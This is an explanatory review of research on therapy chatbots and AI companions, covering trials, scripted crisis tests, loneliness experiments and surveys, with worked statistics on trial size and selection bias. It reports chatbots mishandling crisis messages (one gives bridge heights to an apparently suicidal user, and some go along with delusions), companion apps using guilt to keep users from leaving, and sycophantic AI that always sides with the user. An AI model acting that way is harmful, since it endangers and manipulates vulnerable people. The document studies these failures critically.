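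Kai users also became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy, according to Dolan. They may have recovered and no longer needed a scarce appointment, or the chatbot may have delayed care for some who still needed a therapist, causing harm that could appear after the trial's last measurement. A follow-up could distinguish these explanations by recording later treatment separately for people who were still unwell.

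The cleanest comparison between a human and a machine covers only one part of a therapist's job, giving written feedback on homework. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a trial that split 263 adults with social anxiety into six groups. Four groups took a nine-week online CBT course and got weekly feedback from either an AI model or one of 13 therapists. The researchers lied to half of these participants about who wrote the feedback, which let them separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of believing it came from a therapist or an AI. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth was put on a waiting list.

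Average scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with human feedback. Neither the actual author of the feedback nor its supposed author made a measurable difference to symptoms, adverse effects or participants' sense of their relationship with the writer. Some participants who had unknowingly received AI feedback wrote back that no one had ever understood them so well.

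Per Carlbring, who led the study, says it did not show that AI can replace psychologists. The study had about 44 people per group, so it could have missed a real difference in either direction, and the team plans a larger one to test equivalence. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it was sent, and none needed changes, which suggests that the model did well. But Bainbridge's irony applies here too, because someone who approves hundreds of good messages in a row may not be paying attention when a bad one arrives.

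An earlier trial compared Woebot with a clinician-led CBT group. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, reports that Woebot was noninferior in reducing depression after four weeks, meaning that any shortfall relative to the human-led group was within a margin set by the researchers. The review notes that the trial reported no significance testing, so the trial adds little evidence.

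Other researchers have judged the quality of the session instead of the patient's recovery. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (2026), Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues had 227 people hold live sessions with a general AI model, the same kind of model with Limbic's clinical software added, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who had conducted each session. Limbic's version scored higher than the therapists on every skill, including empathy and avoiding harm. About 74% of its sessions scored above the level reached by the top tenth of the therapists' sessions.

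Because the raters were blinded, this is strong evidence that a chatbot can conduct a CBT session that experts rate highly. But Limbic ran the study on its own product, and the ratings don't measure whether patients recover. Ratings of a single transcript also can't capture what a therapist may notice over several months, such as that a patient has stopped eating. Rollwage and colleagues do report that among people who used Limbic's app in everyday life, 52% of those with the most exposure to the clinical software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Exposure wasn't randomly assigned, so people who were going to recover anyway may have used the software more.

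*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) covers research that scored chatbot sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbots showed remarkable empathy but often failed to adapt CBT techniques to the individual.

### Who is left out, and who steps in

The people most likely to come to serious harm are mostly missing from these trials. The Kai trial excluded students who were acutely suicidal, psychotic, already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Woebot's trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a current plan or intention to do so. Limbic's excluded people who reported being at risk of harming themselves. These precautions are sensible, and an ethics board would probably insist on them. But when anyone can download a chatbot, its users may be at higher risk than the people in its trial.

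The trials also included human help. Heinz and colleagues report that Therabot's staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. Staff therefore acted 28 times for about 106 users, or roughly once for every four. At that rate, a service with a million users would need more than 260,000 staff actions in the same length of time.

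Kai relies on people too. Software flagged messages that suggested acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed them in real time and could contact the student. A news release on EurekAlert! describes a human support team available around the clock. The Kai and Therabot results therefore apply to chatbots backed by clinicians. A company that removes the clinicians to save money can't assume its chatbot will be as safe. If it keeps them, it has moved some emergency work to people who may each be watching thousands of conversations.

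### How large a trial would have to be

No serious adverse events occurred in the Kai trial, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Four of 336 chatbot users and five of 331 people in group therapy had a brief increase in distress. These results are reassuring about common harms but can't rule out rare ones.

If an event happens to none of the *n* people in a trial, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 336 people, that is 0.9%. If a chatbot seriously harmed 0.5% of its users, or 5,000 in every million, a trial of this size would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of finding no cases.

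Showing that a chatbot causes more harm than the alternative takes far more people. Suppose the share of participants who attempt suicide during a trial is *p*₁ in the comparison group and *p*₂ with the chatbot. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. If one person in 200 attempts suicide in the comparison group and the chatbot doubles that, *p*₁ is 0.005 and *p*₂ is 0.01. The bracket comes to 0.014875 and the squared difference to 0.000025, so each group needs about 4,700 people. With rates ten times higher or lower, the numbers are:

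| Comparison group | With the chatbot | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 47,000 |

At the rates in the middle row, a trial with 330 people per group, close to the size of the Kai trial, would have one or two attempts in the comparison group and three or four in the chatbot group. Chance alone often produces a gap like that. If over a third of participants stopped answering, as in the Kai trial, researchers would have to recruit about 7,250 people per group to end up with 4,700.

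Short trials make rare harms even harder to detect. If one person in 200 attempts suicide in a year, about one in 2,600 does so in four weeks. A trial would need about 61,000 people per group to detect a doubling of that four-week rate. Therabot's trial had 210 people in total.

A trial could feasibly be large enough to detect the harm in the first row of the table, which roughly corresponds to ordinary deterioration. With 430 people per group, it could show whether a chatbot doubles the share of people who get worse from 5% to 10%. But researchers have to count the people who get worse. The average score can improve while a minority declines, so a trial that reports only averages may miss the harm even with enough participants to detect it.

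Combining trials could help with rarer events if they record harm in the same way. The limited safety reporting in the meta-analysis Yesil describes is a serious obstacle to that.

### Scripted crisis tests

In a scripted test, a researcher sends the chatbot a prepared message or plays an invented patient, and experts judge the reply against clinical standards. This lets researchers test how a chatbot responds to suicidal users without exposing thousands of suicidal people to an untested chatbot, which would be unethical.

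In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues published an influential set of scripted tests. In one, they gave language models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence and asked questions such as how willing the model would be to work closely with the person. The answers showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression, and newer and larger models showed no less stigma than older ones.

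Moore's team also wrote messages a patient might send during a crisis or a delusion. One message mentioned losing a job and then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. A good therapist would recognise a possible suicide plan, but a commercial therapy chatbot expressed sympathy about the job and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. Another message was written as if by someone convinced they were already dead, and models often went along with the belief. Human therapists responded appropriately to the same messages about 93% of the time. The general-purpose models did so at most about 80% of the time, and the commercial therapy chatbots did worse.

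This is the most direct evidence against using chatbots instead of humans for people in crisis, because it compares the two on the same task and covers the failures that matter most. But it comes from particular models that companies have since replaced.

Newer results are mixed. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review of the clinical uses of AI, reports that leading models showed substantial gaps in consistency and safety in recent tests, especially when a case continued over several exchanges. It also cites a test in which a model with access to treatment guidelines chose poor treatments for bipolar depression less often than community clinicians did. The clinicians who rated Limbic's sessions in 2026 also judged Limbic's version better than therapists at avoiding harm, although the volunteers in those sessions were not playing out crises like Moore's.

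Safety varies widely between models. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a test of general medical advice, published in February 2026, in which 16 physicians marked 888 answers from four models. They rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.5% of GPT-4o's. A finding that "chatbots" are safe or dangerous may therefore apply only to one company's product at the time of the test.

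Developers use scripted tests too. Before its trial, Woebot's team had staff play 42 invented people, each with a history, a current mood and three negative thoughts, and found no violations of the program's rules. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%. Staff who know what the product is for may also be easier for the program to handle than a frightened person.

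Most scripts are short, but harmful conversations may develop over weeks. A user may return to one idea every night until the chatbot gradually starts to agree, and the lawsuits over deaths include conversations that went on for months. A model that responds well to an alarming first message might respond badly to the same message after 200 friendly ones. Researchers can write longer scripts, but they still have to decide in advance how the patient will react, which is the hardest part to predict.

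Scripted tests also don't measure how often these situations arise. Suppose a test shows that a chatbot mishandles a fifth of crisis messages. That would mean 200 bad replies per million conversations if one conversation in 1,000 contains such a message, but 20 if one in 10,000 does. An August 2026 review described by SmarterArticles found the same gap across the field. It catalogued 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots but concluded that it remains unclear how often models' hallucinations, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) occur, or how much they affect users.

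Scripted tests can't show whether a chatbot's reply leads to harm, because they involve no real user whose next actions researchers could follow. A bad reply doesn't always lead to harm. Someone who is told the height of a bridge might have found it with a search engine anyway, or might close the app and phone a friend. A polite, correct reply with a helpline number can still fail someone who needed another person to stay on the line.

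## Experiments comparing AI companions with people and with nothing

Two rival predictions about how AI companions affect loneliness differ mainly over what the user would do without one. The gap-filling prediction is that a companion provides company when nobody else would, such as at 3 a.m. or after a move to a new city, so any comfort it gives is a gain. The displacement prediction is that a companion takes time or motivation away from human contact. Someone who has already talked through a bad day with a chatbot may not phone a friend, which means the friend loses that contact too.

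Both can be partly true. Suppose an hour with a companion relieves loneliness by *c*, an hour with a person relieves it by *f*, and a share *d* of the companion's time would otherwise have gone to people. If the rest would have gone to something neutral, such as television, the net relief from an hour with the companion is

*c* − *d* × *f*

The companion reduces loneliness only if *d*, the share of time with it that comes out of human contact, is smaller than *c*/*f*, the relief it gives relative to a person. For example, a companion half as good as a person helps as long as less than half of the time spent with it comes out of human contact. If it gives no relief, replacing any human contact increases loneliness. A companion could also lower *f* by making human company less satisfying, or make *d* negative by leading people to see more of each other. Most experiments measure only one of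 these quantities.

### Relief after minutes and after weeks

In a single session, a chatbot can relieve loneliness about as well as a stranger can. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) recruited 601 people online and had them spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or alone with their thoughts. A fifth group talked to a chatbot they were told was a person. Loneliness fell about as much with the chatbot as with a person, and more than with YouTube. Participants had expected less relief than they got.

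The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 participants for failing a comprehension check. Most of those excluded had wrongly answered a question about the survey itself, and the results stayed significant when the researchers included them. But the exclusions left only about 60 participants per group on average. A simple comparison of two groups that size would miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation more than half the time, so people may still have been somewhat better than the chatbot.

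The team also had people use a companion every day for a week. Participants felt less lonely after each session, according to the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). But De Freitas (2026) acknowledges in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the relief did not build up from one session to the next.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia's psychology department, describes a trial that looked for a more lasting change. Researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. On day 15, only the students who had texted a peer were less lonely than at the start, and chatting with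 Sam had worked no better than journaling.

Chatting with Sam did improve students' mood more than journaling, which fits the short-term relief that De Freitas and colleagues found. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy when their partner was a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it.

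De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. The meeting may well explain some of the difference. But the chance to meet and become friends is part of what a fellow student offers as a texting partner.

The trial is strong evidence that a university with lonely first-years should pair them with each other before it buys them a chatbot. It is weaker evidence for a student deciding alone whether to open an app, because the researchers supplied a willing partner and most lonely people have to find one. The journal group is the closer comparison for that student, and relative to that group, the chatbot did no harm but didn't reduce loneliness.

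Replika, a commercial companion app, produced a similar result. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 who finished the 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a broad scale covering friendships, family and belonging) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

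The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company than the word-game group on days 7 and 14, at about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a five-point scale. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. The questions asked whether participants wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now". Higher scores could mean that chatting made people more eager to see others, which would be evidence against displacement, or that Replika left them feeling that they lacked company or support.

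AI companions did better when compared with no activity. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students given nothing, and felt more connected to their university. Some of that advantage may come from students expecting to get better, as in the waitlist trials of therapy chatbots.

### What researchers assigned and what participants chose

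*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial by MIT and OpenAI, which analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. The trial is easy to misread because its best-known result is a correlation, even though the experiment was randomised.

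Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people and depended on the chatbot more. But they chose how long to use it. They were asked to spend at least five minutes a day, and their average daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest explanation, that lonely people used the chatbot more from the first day. It can't rule out the effects of events during the month. For example, someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also use the chatbot more.

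The trial had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less by the end, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The randomised part of the trial compares versions of ChatGPT. At the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who used text, and people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics.

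Even these comparisons are flawed, because the chatbot version affected how long people used it. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who all spent six minutes a day therefore matches typical voice users with unusually heavy text users, who may have been lonelier for other reasons. The analysis also left out more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, some for missing daily tasks or using the chatbot too little.

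Similarly, participants in Guingrich and Graziano's trial who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships. How humanlike they found it did not correlate with their scores on the separate social health scale, so the link may arise partly because people who like a product rate all its effects generously.

### Whether AI replaces contact with people

In the most direct test of displacement, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day participants interacted with more people in person. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness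 was 0.16 standard deviations.

An effect of 0.10 is small. It would move someone of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. General well-being didn't change significantly.

Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. An AI companion might displace more human contact than ChatGPT did, because its purpose is company, or less, if people use it mainly on evenings when nobody is around.

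The result has several limitations. Participants knew how long their break was, and many may have expected a long one to help. At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported using ChatGPT much less than the one-day group did, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. If people overstated how much their habits had changed, they may also have overstated how much less lonely they felt. More of the one-day group dropped out (26%, compared with 14%), although an analysis that allowed for this gave similar results. The study also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably removed the most attached users.

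The benefit of the break also didn't depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day. That is some evidence against the idea, suggested by the correlation in the MIT and OpenAI trial, that each extra daily minute with AI adds loneliness.

A companion could also leave the amount of human contact unchanged but make it less rewarding. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal dilemmas with an AI model 12 times over three weeks. One version consistently took the user's side, while another stayed neutral. Users of the first version spent just as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, but rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7.

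The trial's 1,364 participants included a group without AI, but that group filled in surveys only at the start and end, while the researchers measured satisfaction weekly. The result therefore shows that flattery does some harm compared with neutral advice, but not whether the neutral AI was better or worse than no AI.

In a separate experiment by the same team, people who had just talked to a flattering chatbot felt less need to discuss the problem further. They also expected that it would take more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them. If chatbots displace the motivation to talk to other people, it would begin this way, although people sometimes have conversations they expect to be hard.

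Using AI for support also makes people more inclined to use it again. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70% would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. A short conversation with a stranger likewise made people more willing to talk to strangers.

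Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in new data from the MIT and OpenAI trial. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share who said they would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 32% to 43% over the month, and the share who said they would discuss them with a person fell from 83% to 72%. Both shares barely moved among people assigned to non-personal topics. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this is better evidence of cause than the link between heavy use and loneliness. But these figures reflect what people said they would do, and most still said they would talk to a person.

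Companies can also make a chatbot warmer, which may increase attachment without making people less lonely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it behave more or less as if it sought a relationship with the user, and participants talked to it every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, each by about six points on a 100-point scale.

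They had no measurable effect on emotional health or social health (a combined measure of loneliness and social connection). The trial was large enough to rule out a difference of much more than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats didn't improve these outcomes either, so a lack of memory is a less likely explanation for Sam's poor result in British Columbia.

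### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers compared | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatbot, person, YouTube, nothing | 15 minutes | Chatbot about as good as a person |
| UBC Psychology | Chatbot, peer, journal | 2 weeks | Only the peer group became less lonely |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika, word games | 3 weeks | No difference in loneliness or social health |
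| Fang and colleagues | Versions of ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Slight differences in loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer and colder AI | 4 weeks | More attachment, same social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering and neutral AI | 3 weeks | Less satisfaction with human contact, same amount of it |
| Zhao and colleagues | Long and short breaks from AI | 2 weeks | Less loneliness and more contact after a long break |

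The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt just after talking, while the British Columbia researchers asked about loneliness after two weeks. A chatbot can lift someone's mood every evening without changing how lonely that person is in general.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial, which 155 people finished, could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so its results are compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect. Detecting an effect of 0.10 by comparing final scores would take about 1,570 people per group, though adjusting for starting scores and measuring people repeatedly both reduce that number. Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect effects of 0.3, so their figure of 0.10 needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

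The result also depends on who is in the sample. A new student surrounded by other new students has many chances for human contact to lose, and a texting partner may lead to more contact. Elizabeth Dunn, the British Columbia trial's senior author, says AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

In the formula, *c* looks positive just after a conversation and close to zero over several weeks, at least compared with a journal or a word game. Over two weeks, *f* was clearly positive for students. For AI assistants, *d* is probably above zero but small. So a companion probably gives brief comfort to someone with other people around, but may slightly reduce their human contact. The size of that reduction is a guess, since no trial in the table measured all three quantities for the same companion.

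### People who look for a companion

The trials mostly gave chatbots to people who hadn't asked for a companion. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, about 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it at all, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. People who keep a companion for years are therefore unlike the average participant, who stops using it when the payments end.

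Whether people want an AI also affects how much it comforts them. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants rated the AI clearly above a human stranger only if they had wanted an AI, though its replies were equally empathetic to both groups. Trials that assign companions to everyone may therefore understate the relief for people who seek them out. They could also understate displacement, because those people may use a companion for hours a day, while the trials typically asked for five or ten minutes.

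None of these experiments lasted longer than six weeks, so they could miss slower harms, such as friendships that weaken over years of fewer calls. The companion's appeal may also fade before such harm occurs. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only four points. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower well-being through less human contact, but like other longer-term evidence, it comes from people who chose their own level of use.

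Commercial apps may try to keep users from leaving in ways that a researcher's chatbot does not. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when a user tried to leave, such as making the user feel guilty for neglecting the companion. These tactics made people stay longer. De Freitas suggests the tactics exploit the urge to look after someone in distress, so a user might give a chatbot the care that would otherwise go to a friend.

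The trials also didn't count harm that human contact would have caused, such as bullying or exploitation, although avoiding such harm is central to the argument for substituting AI companions for people. The human partners were fellow participants who mostly exchanged texts for a short time, so they had little opportunity to cause it. Shi and colleagues found that people who talked to a stranger felt less judged than they had expected, so fear of judgement probably keeps some people away from conversations that would have gone well.

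But that finding doesn't extend to someone whose main human contact is an abusive partner. For that person *f* is negative, and an AI companion that takes time away from the partner reduces harm even if it provides no comfort.

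## Surveys and follow-up studies of people who turn to chatbots for support

Surveys reach people who sought out a chatbot on their own, whom most trials miss. They can also show whether these people are seeing a therapist, have stopped seeing one, have close friends, or have nobody else to turn to.

### Who else chatbot users can turn to

Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49. About 35% used AI at least one day a week to deal with mental health concerns. Of those 638 users, four-fifths had seen a mental health professional (172 were seeing one at the time and 339 had only in the past), and 127 never had.

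Ueda asked those with such experience whether they had seen professionals more or less often since they began using AI.

| | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In counselling now | 172 | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| In counselling only in the past | 339 | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Both groups | 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |

In the bottom row, twice as many people cut their visits as increased them, but the whole gap comes from people who had already left counselling. Some of them may have finished treatment or lost their insurance before they ever used a chatbot, so the gap doesn't establish that chatbots replaced counselling. Among people still in counselling, more had increased their visits than had cut them. This doesn't prove that chatbots send people to therapists either, because anyone who quit therapy for a chatbot would be in the second row.

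About half of the 83 heaviest users went to professionals less often, compared with a quarter of casual users. The chatbot may have replaced the therapist, or people who lost a therapist may have used the chatbot more.

Cost and waiting lists seem to matter less than fears of burdening others or being judged. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About 71% were in therapy or on psychiatric medication, and only 15% had received no professional care in the past year. Asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone and 53% feared judgement or misunderstanding, while 31% said they couldn't afford professional help and 29% that they couldn't get it soon enough. The survey listed more answer options about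 relationships than about access, which may have tilted the result a little.

Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Most of this group, then, had a friend or therapist they were reluctant to tell. The chatbot replaced a human conversation only if they would otherwise have overcome that reluctance, which a survey can't determine.

In Varadarajan and colleagues' sample, 33 people (about 16%) had no support except AI, and 70% of them had thought about suicide in the past year. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether AI replaced these people's other support or they had none when they started using it.

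Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports that the share of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. That is close to the 19.8% of adolescents who get counselling. If all the growth had come out of counselling, counselling would have shrunk by about a quarter, which clinics would surely have noticed. Most of the new use probably replaced something else, such as talking to a friend, using a search engine or telling no one. Many therapists also see patients who use AI alongside therapy. In a survey reported in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, as many as 77% of US psychologists said their patients were using AI for some purpose.

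Not everyone who uses an AI companion is alone. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, from fictional heroes to simulated partners. Of the 1,182 users who answered the first survey for *Living with AI Companions*, 59% were in a romantic relationship. In an earlier survey by the same Stanford-led team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*), people with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. Only 12% of the 1,131 users gave companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner". Asking people why they use an app therefore misses many who have a companion but didn't set out to find one.

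### Why lonely users don't prove that companions cause loneliness

Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and an AI companion has no effect on anyone. Lonely people have more reason to try it, so 40% of them do, compared with 10% of the others. A survey would find:

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Non-users | 120 | 720 | 14% |

Users are three and a half times as likely to be lonely, although the companion had no effect on their loneliness. This is reverse causation, because loneliness led people to use the companion, but the survey makes it look as if using it made them lonely.

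Even a helpful companion app can look harmful. If this one cured a quarter of its lonely users, 60 of its 160 users, or 38%, would still be lonely, far above 14%. If the 20 cured users then deleted the app, a survey of the remaining 140 would find 43% of them lonely and would include none of the people it had cured. This effect is called selection, and it occurs when the people in a group differ from those outside it in ways that affect the result.

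Surveying the same people twice makes the benefit visible. Among the 200 who were lonely at the start, 60 of the 80 users are still lonely, compared with all 120 non-users. But this comparison can fail when something happens between the surveys. If 50 people who weren't lonely at first lose a partner, become lonely and then download the companion, the second survey will show them as new users who have become lonely, and the companion will look like the cause.

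The Stanford survey asked people only once. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang and colleagues reported lower well-being among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship. The standardised coefficient was −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25) when they adjusted for how intensively people used chatbots, but −0.22 when they adjusted instead for the size of people's offline networks. Since changing the adjustment cut the estimate by about half, it could easily have changed again if the researchers had measured illness, bereavement or money trouble.

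Some users' distress clearly began before they used a chatbot. In the chats that 237 participants donated, the most revealing conversations were often about emotional distress (61%) or suicidal thoughts (18%). Some users described long-standing problems that began with childhood trauma, so an app they downloaded as adults can't have caused those problems.

The survey counts against the idea that companions make up for missing friends. People with small networks had lower well-being, and using chatbots mainly for companionship made no meaningful difference to that link. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further, quoting Diyi Yang, who leads the lab, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". She may be right, but the survey measured loneliness only once, so it can't show whether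 loneliness rose.

Other one-off surveys found different results. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, while personality and social network size were among the factors that mattered. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and that the difference was largest among those with few human ties. Chatbots may be filling a gap in human company, as proponents hope, or more sociable and capable pensioners may be more likely to learn to use them.

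### Following the same people for a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four Western countries over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that they ran four surveys, four months apart, and that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all of them. In each survey, 26 to 30% had recently used a chatbot socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on a life decision.

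People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose use had risen tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Together, these results would suggest that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other, but the second result depends on a single question about isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

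Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that connection is part of a stable self-image, so any change would be subtle, while isolation is a feeling that changes more easily. Another possibility is that a single question picks up long difficult periods, which would raise both chatbot use and later isolation. The surveys partly guard against this by asking about major life events. A breakup lowered people's sense of connection but was not associated with more chatbot use, so breakups, at least, don't seem to explain the pattern.

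Loneliness predicted chatbot use on both measures, but chatbot use predicted loneliness on only one. So the study is stronger evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots than that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution about drawing strong conclusions.

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year to try to measure directly how much chatbot use displaces human contact. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the second survey spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a well-being loss of about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced human contact, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to roughly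 the 49th.

Even that small figure may not be an effect of the companion. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen, let alone whether the chatbot use came first. People who already saw little of others may have turned to the chatbot because they had more free time. Use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later, after adjusting for earlier well-being and current use.

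Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, largely because many had left the platform that recruited them. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, so both were underrepresented. The researchers corrected for this by modelling who came back, but that correction is only as good as the data used in the model. The team's earlier survey of the same service had linked more intensive use to higher well-being, the opposite of this study's result, so neither study is a safe basis for saying that heavy use harms people in general.

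*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found similarly mixed results. Students who felt supported by a chatbot were later less lonely but also more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

### Comparing users with people like them

A team led by Aalto University in Finland studied Reddit posts instead of relying on people's memories. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected the posts of 1,984 people who wrote about "my Replika", from a year before each person's first post in a Replika forum to a year after it. They compared them with three groups of Reddit users: those who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, those who posted about voice assistants, and those who posted about neither.

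The team first matched each Replika user with people whose earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress were similar. Matching reduced the largest difference between the groups on any of these traits from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.23, just under the usual limit of 0.25. It may have done less to reduce differences in traits the researchers couldn't measure.

The researchers then subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as a lifelong tendency to write gloomy posts. The share of posts that software classified as lonely rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. The share classified as expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points more. Replika users also wrote more about other people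 and relationships.

The method can't correct for a misfortune that happens around the time someone starts using a companion, and the Aalto team's interviews suggest this is common. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the 18 companion users the team interviewed often described starting during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship. One chose a character who resembled a partner they had lost. A bereaved person's posts would probably become sadder that year with or without Replika. Joining a forum where people discuss loneliness may also change what someone writes more than it changes how they feel.

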